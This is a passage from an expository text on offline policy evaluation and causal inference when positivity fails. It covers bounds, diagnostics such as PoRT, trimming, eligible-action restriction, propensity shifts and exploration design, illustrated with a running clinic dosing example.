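The effect of an error in L depends on how far the policy goes beyond the data. In Koo and colleagues' simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time on average when L was half its correct value. When L was a quarter of its correct value, average coverage was 93%, and four of the six designs fell below 95%. These designs had fairly regular outcome functions, so the averages are little evidence of how the intervals would perform if there were a sudden toxic effect.

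The distance measure also needs justifying. To interpret L = 0.1 per severity point, someone must first decide that the step from 3 to 4 is comparable to the step from 5 to 6. With many covariates, most people are far from each other, so even a moderate L gives very wide bounds. The Wasserstein sets discussed earlier depend on distance in a similar way.

Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision and finding how large L can be before the bound no longer supports it. For one of the Yahoo policies, the lower bound on the click rate stays above 4.5% as long as L is at most 0.5, and people who know the site can judge whether that limit is plausible. At the three-dose clinic, the lower bound for giving severe patients the high dose is 0.68 − 0.4L, for L up to 0.5. A manager who wants a guaranteed value of 0.60 would need L to be at most 0.2, but L must be larger than that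 to fit the logged data.

### Several decisions in a row

An unseen treatment early in a sequence creates an additional problem, because the analyst doesn't know what state the patient will be in afterwards. *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) handles this without assuming smoothness. Its uncertainty set contains every environment that would produce the same distribution of data as the true one. For rewards between 0 and 1, Miyaguchi proves that one "truncated" environment gives the lowest value for every policy. This environment matches the true one for every pair of state and treatment that the data can contain. Any other pair gives zero reward and leads to an artificial state where the reward is always zero.

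In the earlier example with side effects, the worst transition depended on what the policy did next. Here, an unseen pair leads to the artificial state, where no policy can improve its position, so the worst case is the same for all policies. The analyst can therefore treat the problem as ordinary offline learning in the truncated environment.

If a policy produces only pairs that the data can contain, its worst-case value equals its true value. With a single decision, the method gives the lower Manski bound, which is 0.48 for "none if mild, high if severe". With more decisions, the penalty depends on when the policy uses an unseen treatment. Suppose a patient makes ten visits, each worth 0.5 under the usual treatment. A policy that uses an unseen treatment at the last visit has a worst-case total of 4.5. If it uses that treatment at the first visit, the worst-case total is 0, even if it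 would return to the usual treatment right after.

Miyaguchi also shows that at least one policy with the highest worst-case value uses only treatments that the logging policy could have chosen in the states the data cover, so the method gives the analyst no reason to try an unseen treatment. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes the drawback of staying within the data. When the logging policy doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantee includes a constant gap in value between the best policy and the best one that the data support, and more records don't remove it. At the three-dose clinic, the gap is 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08.

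The number of records needed to come within ε of the best worst-case value grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. Miyaguchi compares this with an earlier method whose requirement grows as 1/ε⁶, where halving ε takes 64 times as many. The new guarantee requires the chosen families of functions to contain the right value function and policy, but it doesn't require the log to cover the best policy. It also includes a form of the coverage coefficient, measured in the truncated environment, which can be very large. This coefficient is always finite with finitely many states and treatments, but may be infinite with continuous ones.

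A smoothness assumption could make the bounds less severe than zero forever. Koo and colleagues leave this extension to future work and note that it would need a covered region and a value of L at every time point.

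## How can one check positivity, and what can be changed when it fails?

Bounds on unseen treatments start from a list of the treatments that the logging policy could never have chosen. That list is hard to draw up because a treatment that never appears in the records may still have been possible, however many records there are.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose a log contains 600 mild patients and none of them received the high dose. If each had the same propensity p, independently of the others, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.005. With 95% confidence, the analyst can rule out propensities above about 0.5%, but nothing lower. After zero occurrences among n cases, the upper 95% limit is approximately

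3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 patients, and no number of patients would lower it to zero.

The limit also applies only to the group's average propensity. If a rule barred half of these patients from the high dose, the other 300 could have had a propensity of up to 1%.

Knowing how treatment was assigned is therefore more useful than a test. In the Michigan voting experiment, the assignment rule gives every propensity exactly, so if nobody in some small group received a particular treatment, that must be due to chance. Knowing the design can also reveal a real gap. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod, and recommends first checking that both were available to every patient. In one analysis, the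 researchers deliberately included patients from before fingolimod became available, whose propensity for it was zero. This moved the results further from the main analysis than any other choice they tested.

*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) argues that treatment probabilities are very rarely exactly zero, because people sometimes break even the rules against dangerous or illegal treatments. For a fixed dataset, the paper treats impossible and very rare treatments as the same problem. The difference still matters when deciding whether to wait for more data.

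Many researchers report no check of either kind. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 68% never mentioned positivity and 25% reported a check for violations.

### Counts and estimated propensities

The simplest check is a table of counts by context and treatment, like the one for the three-dose clinic, where the smallest expected count was 30. This works only when there are few contexts, because with many covariates a lot of cells will be empty, as in the smaller cities of the voting experiment.

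Analysts then usually fit a propensity model and plot its estimates separately for treated and untreated people. Ranges of the estimates that contain only one group suggest poor overlap, but a smooth model can hide covariate values at which only one group appears.

Suppose a clinic has five equally large groups of patients, with severity scores from 1 to 5. Doctors give the high dose to half of the patients in each group except the group with a score of 3, which never receives it. The analyst fits a logistic regression in which the log-odds of the high dose are linear in the score. Because the pattern is symmetric around 3, the fitted line is flat and the estimated propensity is 0.4 for everyone, so a plot of the estimated propensities appears to show perfect overlap.

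The importance weights for "high for everyone" look fine too. Every treated patient has a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the weights add up to the number of records, as they should. In effect, the estimate fills in the missing group with the average of the other four. The analyst can see the gap only by averaging the weights within each score. The average should be close to 1 for every score, but it is 0 for a score of 3 and 1.25 for the others.

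A model with a separate propensity for each score would reveal this gap. With many covariates, though, every model has to estimate a patient's propensity partly from dissimilar patients, and different models can give quite different propensities. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, add that extreme estimates identify individuals but not the characteristics they share.

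### Importance weights under the target policy

For a particular policy, the weights are more informative than the propensities because treatments the policy never chooses get zero weight. The analyst can check the largest weight, the effective sample size and, as above, the average weight in each kind of context.

When treatment involves several decisions, the weights multiply, so the analyst should repeat these checks after each decision. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends comparing the groups' characteristics before and after weighting, and using the bootstrap, which resamples the records many times, to measure how uncertain the weights are.

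However, Ring and Schomaker repeat a warning from Petersen and colleagues that a region with no records produces no extreme weights, even though any record there would have one, because only recorded cases have weights. Petersen and colleagues also proposed a parametric bootstrap. The analyst generates artificial datasets from fitted models, so that the true effect is known, and measures the estimator's average error on them. Ring and Schomaker note that the result tends to understate the bias and applies only to the chosen estimator, so a small error is weak reassurance, though a large one is still a useful warning.

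### Searching for subgroups

The Positivity Regression Trees (PoRT) method searches for groups of people who rarely or never receive a treatment. A regression tree splits the records repeatedly, for example by age and then by income, to find groups with different treatment rates. PoRT first fits a tree for each covariate alone, then for each pair, and so on up to a maximum number of covariates that the analyst chooses. It flags any group that is large enough and has a treatment rate below a threshold. Covariates that reveal a problem are left out of later rounds.

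Chatton and colleagues use the threshold

5 / (√n · ln n)

For a log of 1,000 records this is about 2.3%, so the high dose, which 5% of mild patients received, would pass. For 100 records it is about 10.9%, and the same 5% would fail. The test therefore checks whether a treatment is common enough for the size of the log, and a treatment that was possible can still fail it.

The researchers applied PoRT to 6,224 university students in a study of childhood exposure to violence and later violence towards partners. They found no positivity problem with the exposure itself. They then considered setting every student's religious involvement to the highest level, and PoRT flagged 14 groups in which that level was too rare. One group had a single highly religious student among 57, a rate of about 2%, which is just below the threshold of 2.1%. A second such student would have lifted the group above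 the threshold. Another group had no highly religious students among 12, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

A search over many small groups will find some zeros by chance, so it is best to have someone who knows the field judge these flags. Chatton and colleagues judged that the gap in the group of 57 was probably due to chance, because parents' education doesn't prevent anyone from being religious. Their search could also miss a gap in a group defined by three covariates, because their trees used at most two at a time.

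An extension called sPoRT covers sequences of treatments. According to Ring and Schomaker, its developers had so far considered only treatments with two options.

### Checks for continuous treatments

Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic counts "effective data points". For each person, it adds up the records near that person's context and the dose the new policy would give them, with less weight on records further away. The analyst chooses the distance at which a record counts as half a data point. As a rule of thumb, Ring and Schomaker suggest half a standard deviation for the treatment and one standard deviation for each covariate. With the bell-shaped weighting they recommend, a record at twice the chosen distance counts as 1/16 of a data point.

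The diagnostic was tested on simulated data with 350 records and two kinds of people. When the two kinds received completely separate ranges of doses, the diagnostic showed almost no support for giving everyone the same dose, and both estimators tested were far from the truth. When the ranges barely overlapped, support was still poor, but one estimator did well because its assumed curve happened to be right. A low count therefore means the answer depends on extrapolation, which may or may not be accurate.

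Bao and Schomaker's *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) defines the non-overlap ratio of a dose as the share of people for whom that dose is unsupported. For each context, the supported doses are the highest-density ones that together contain, say, 95% of the probability.

Suppose doses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mg, around 5 mg for mild patients and 10 mg for severe ones. The supported ranges are about 3 to 7 mg and 8 to 12 mg. If 60% of patients are mild, the non-overlap ratio is 0.6 at 10 mg and 0.4 at 5 mg. It is 1 at 7.5 mg, which lies between the two groups' averages but outside both supported ranges.

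The measure doesn't work for doses spread evenly over a range, as at the clinic with doses from 0 to 20 mg. All doses there have the same density, so any set containing 95% of them would qualify.

For policies that change several treatments at once, Koo and colleagues calculate the share of people whom the policy keeps inside the region covered by the data. In their simulations, this share predicted how often standard intervals missed the true value better than the sample size did. Of ten candidate pesticide policies, only the one that cut all seven classes proportionally kept nearly everyone inside that region.

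### Trimming the population

When positivity fails, an analyst can change the population, the policy or the data. Trimming changes the population by dropping people with zero or very small propensities, so the estimated treatment effect applies only to people who could have received either option.

In the version of the three-dose clinic where no severe patient received the high dose, a comparison of the high dose with no drug can keep only the mild patients. Their mean outcome is 0.5 on the high dose and 0.8 without it, so the trimmed effect is −0.3.

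For a whole dose–response curve, Bao and Schomaker define a trimmed version that averages, at each dose, over the people for whom that dose is supported, so the population can change along the curve. At this clinic, the curve would be 0.56 for no drug, 0.62 for the low dose and 0.50 for the high dose. The high-dose figure describes only mild patients, so part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.50 comes from comparing different people.

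### Restricting the policy to eligible treatments

An analyst can limit the treatments that a policy may choose instead of dropping people. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows why a search over policies may need such a limit. Many methods use self-normalised importance weighting, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of records. A policy can then get a high estimate by choosing treatments that the patients who did badly did not receive, which gives those patients zero weight.

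At the clinic with no severe patients on the high dose, severe patients contribute nothing to the estimate for the policy "none if mild, high if severe". In 1,000 records, the mild patients have a total weight of 600 and a weighted outcome of 480, so the self-normalised estimate is 480/600 = 0.80. The policy "none if mild, low if severe" has an estimate of 0.68, which is its true value. The search would choose the first policy because its estimate leaves out every severe patient. Testing it on held-out records wouldn't help, since they also have no severe patients on the high dose.

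The proposed algorithm, POELA, allows a treatment only if someone with a similar context received it:

A(x) = {a : some record (x′, a) has distance(x, x′) ≤ δ}

This prevents the search from ignoring whole groups of patients. If the probability of each treatment changes by at most L per unit of distance, the total weight of the records near any recorded patient is at least 1 − δLK, where K is the number of treatments. With 25 treatments, this lower bound is positive only if δL is below 0.04.

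The choice of δ also matters near a boundary. Suppose doctors give the high dose only to patients with a severity score above 0.5. A distance of δ = 0.05 then makes the high dose eligible for a patient with a score of 0.46, even though that patient's propensity for receiving it is zero.

Liu and her co-authors compared POELA with a method that sets a minimum on the estimated propensity. That method has the weakness described earlier, that the model may assign a positive probability to a treatment that no similar patient received. In records of 14,971 patients with sepsis, POELA's policy had an estimated value of 92.3 on held-out data, compared with 90.2 for the minimum-propensity method and 81.1 for the clinicians' own decisions. POELA's effective sample size was also larger, at 437 against 298. The two methods' 95% intervals overlap, so the evidence that POELA's policy is better is modest.

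A restricted search answers the question "Which policy is best among those that use treatments already tried on similar patients?"

### Shifting propensities

A third response is to change how often people receive a treatment, starting from the probabilities they already had. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, build on incremental propensity interventions, which Edward Kennedy proposed in 2019. For a choice between treatment and no treatment, let p(x) be the propensity of treatment. The new policy treats with probability

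d(x) = δ(x)p(x) / [δ(x)p(x) + 1 − p(x)]

Here δ(x) is the factor by which the policy multiplies the odds of treatment, not a distance. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the analyst can choose a different value for each context.

In the original three-dose clinic, severe patients received the high dose with probability 0.30. Count the high dose as treatment and the other two options together as no treatment, in their existing proportions. With δ = 3.5, the new probability is

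3.5 × 0.30 / (3.5 × 0.30 + 0.70) = 1.05/1.75 = 0.60

The mean outcome for severe patients is 0.7 on the high dose and about 0.414 on the existing mix of the other two. The shift therefore raises their average from 0.50 to about 0.586. If mild patients' treatment stays the same, the policy's value rises from 0.656 to about 0.690.

If severe patients' propensity had been zero, the formula would give

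3.5 × 0 / (3.5 × 0 + 1) = 0

and every other finite δ would give the same result. A propensity of 1 likewise stays at 1. The method needs no positivity assumption because the shifted policy never uses a treatment that the logging policy couldn't have chosen.

The importance weights are also bounded by the larger of δ and 1/δ, however small the propensity is. In the example, a severe patient on the high dose has a weight of 2. Very large values of δ bring back the original difficulty, because the policy then approaches treating everyone whose propensity is non-zero.

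Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated people in two groups. A typical member had about a 29% chance of treatment in one group and about 2% in the other, and the learned policy had to treat both groups at nearly the same average rate. Over 100 repetitions, two of the three new estimators produced the best policies, and the three standard methods did worst. The third new estimator, which used only weighting, varied widely.

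A second test used hospital records of patients with diabetes but simulated the outcomes, because the real data couldn't identify them. The new methods again did better than the standard ones. In both tests, however, only the new methods could choose rules that randomise, so avoiding the positivity assumption may not explain the whole difference.

The question is now what would happen if doctors became more or less inclined to give this treatment. The answer is useful for evaluating a new guideline or incentive, but shifting propensities in this way preserves existing exclusions. If the second group's propensity had been exactly zero, doctors would have treated no one in it under any shift, and the equal-rate rule would have allowed almost no treatment in the first group either.

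### Moving doses to supported values

For continuous treatments, Bao and Schomaker give each person the target dose if it is supported for them and the nearest supported dose otherwise. In the earlier example, if the target is 10 mg, severe patients would get 10 mg and mild patients about 7 mg.

The motivating data come from children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda who took efavirenz, and the question was how the risk of treatment failure depends on the drug's concentration in the blood. Children break down the drug at different speeds, so some can't realistically reach a high concentration and others can't realistically reach a low one. Most concentrations in the data are between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L.

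The new curve shows what would happen if we aimed for a given concentration and got each child as close to it as is realistic. That may be what a doctor needs to know, but the curve is easy to misread. In the earlier example, every target above about 12 mg leads to the same doses, so the curve is flat from there on, even if larger doses would change the outcome. Plotting the non-overlap ratio beside the curve would show why it is flat.

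### When the missing cases are the ones that matter

One objection to these responses is that they leave out the cases that prompted the question. At the clinic with no severe patients on the high dose, trimming gave an effect of −0.3 compared with no drug. If the high dose would have raised severe patients' mean outcome from 0.2 to 0.7, the effect over all patients is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02. The trimmed estimate then has the wrong sign for the whole population because it omits the severe patients, who would benefit. Koo and colleagues similarly object that redefining a policy to avoid unsupported values "moves the goalposts".

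The log contains no answer for the cases that trimming removes, so any method that reports one gets it from an assumption. Trimming at least makes the omission visible. A trimmed analysis can also support a policy for everyone, which changes treatment where the log has evidence and leaves the other patients' treatment as it is. The log identifies the value of that policy without extrapolation.

This reply is reasonable when the analyst reports who was left out and doesn't apply the result to them. It doesn't help a clinic that has to decide whether severe patients should get the high dose. For that decision, the analyst can keep the original question and report bounds.

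Tamano's DOLCE is another way to keep the original question, and it uses contexts from earlier visits. Patients who were severe at the last visit may include some who are mild today and received the high dose. DOLCE calculates importance weights from the earlier context, where overlap may hold, and uses those patients to correct an outcome model. The correction is unbiased only if the model's error, for a given earlier context and treatment, doesn't depend on today's severity. The clinic can't check this condition for severe patients on the high dose, the most important case, because it has no such patients.

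### Planning exploration

The clinic can collect the missing data if it is willing to try the missing treatment. It could randomly give the high dose to 5% of severe patients and record that probability with each decision. Random assignment creates a known minimum propensity without adding confounding.

With 40% of patients severe, the clinic would collect about 20 such records per 1,000 patients. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.045, which is small enough to distinguish a mean of 0.7 from the low dose's mean of 0.5.

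Suppose the high dose is toxic and has a mean of 0.1. Each exploratory treatment then reduces expected health by 0.4 on the health scale. For 100 such treatments the total expected loss is 40, whether the clinic collects them from 5,000 patients at a rate of 5% or from 25,000 at a rate of 1%. The lower rate takes longer, but it gives the staff more time to notice harm and stop.

Even when the logging policy explores at every step, few logged episodes may match a given policy over a long sequence of decisions. In the tumour-treatment simulator used in the POELA paper, the logging policy followed a fixed schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random between two options, so every propensity was 0.15 or 0.85. A policy of always following the schedule would match all 30 monthly decisions in only about 0.8% of episodes (0.85³⁰), or about 8 of the 1,000 used for training. Two importance-weighting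 methods without the eligibility rule overestimated the value of their policies by about 16 points on average, on a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100.

If the clinic already has a new policy in mind, it can randomise once, at the first visit, and assign 5% of patients to follow that policy throughout. About 5% of the histories will then match the policy, however many visits there are. If the clinic rules out the high dose for severe patients on safety grounds, it can use neither design, and the gap will remain in every future log.
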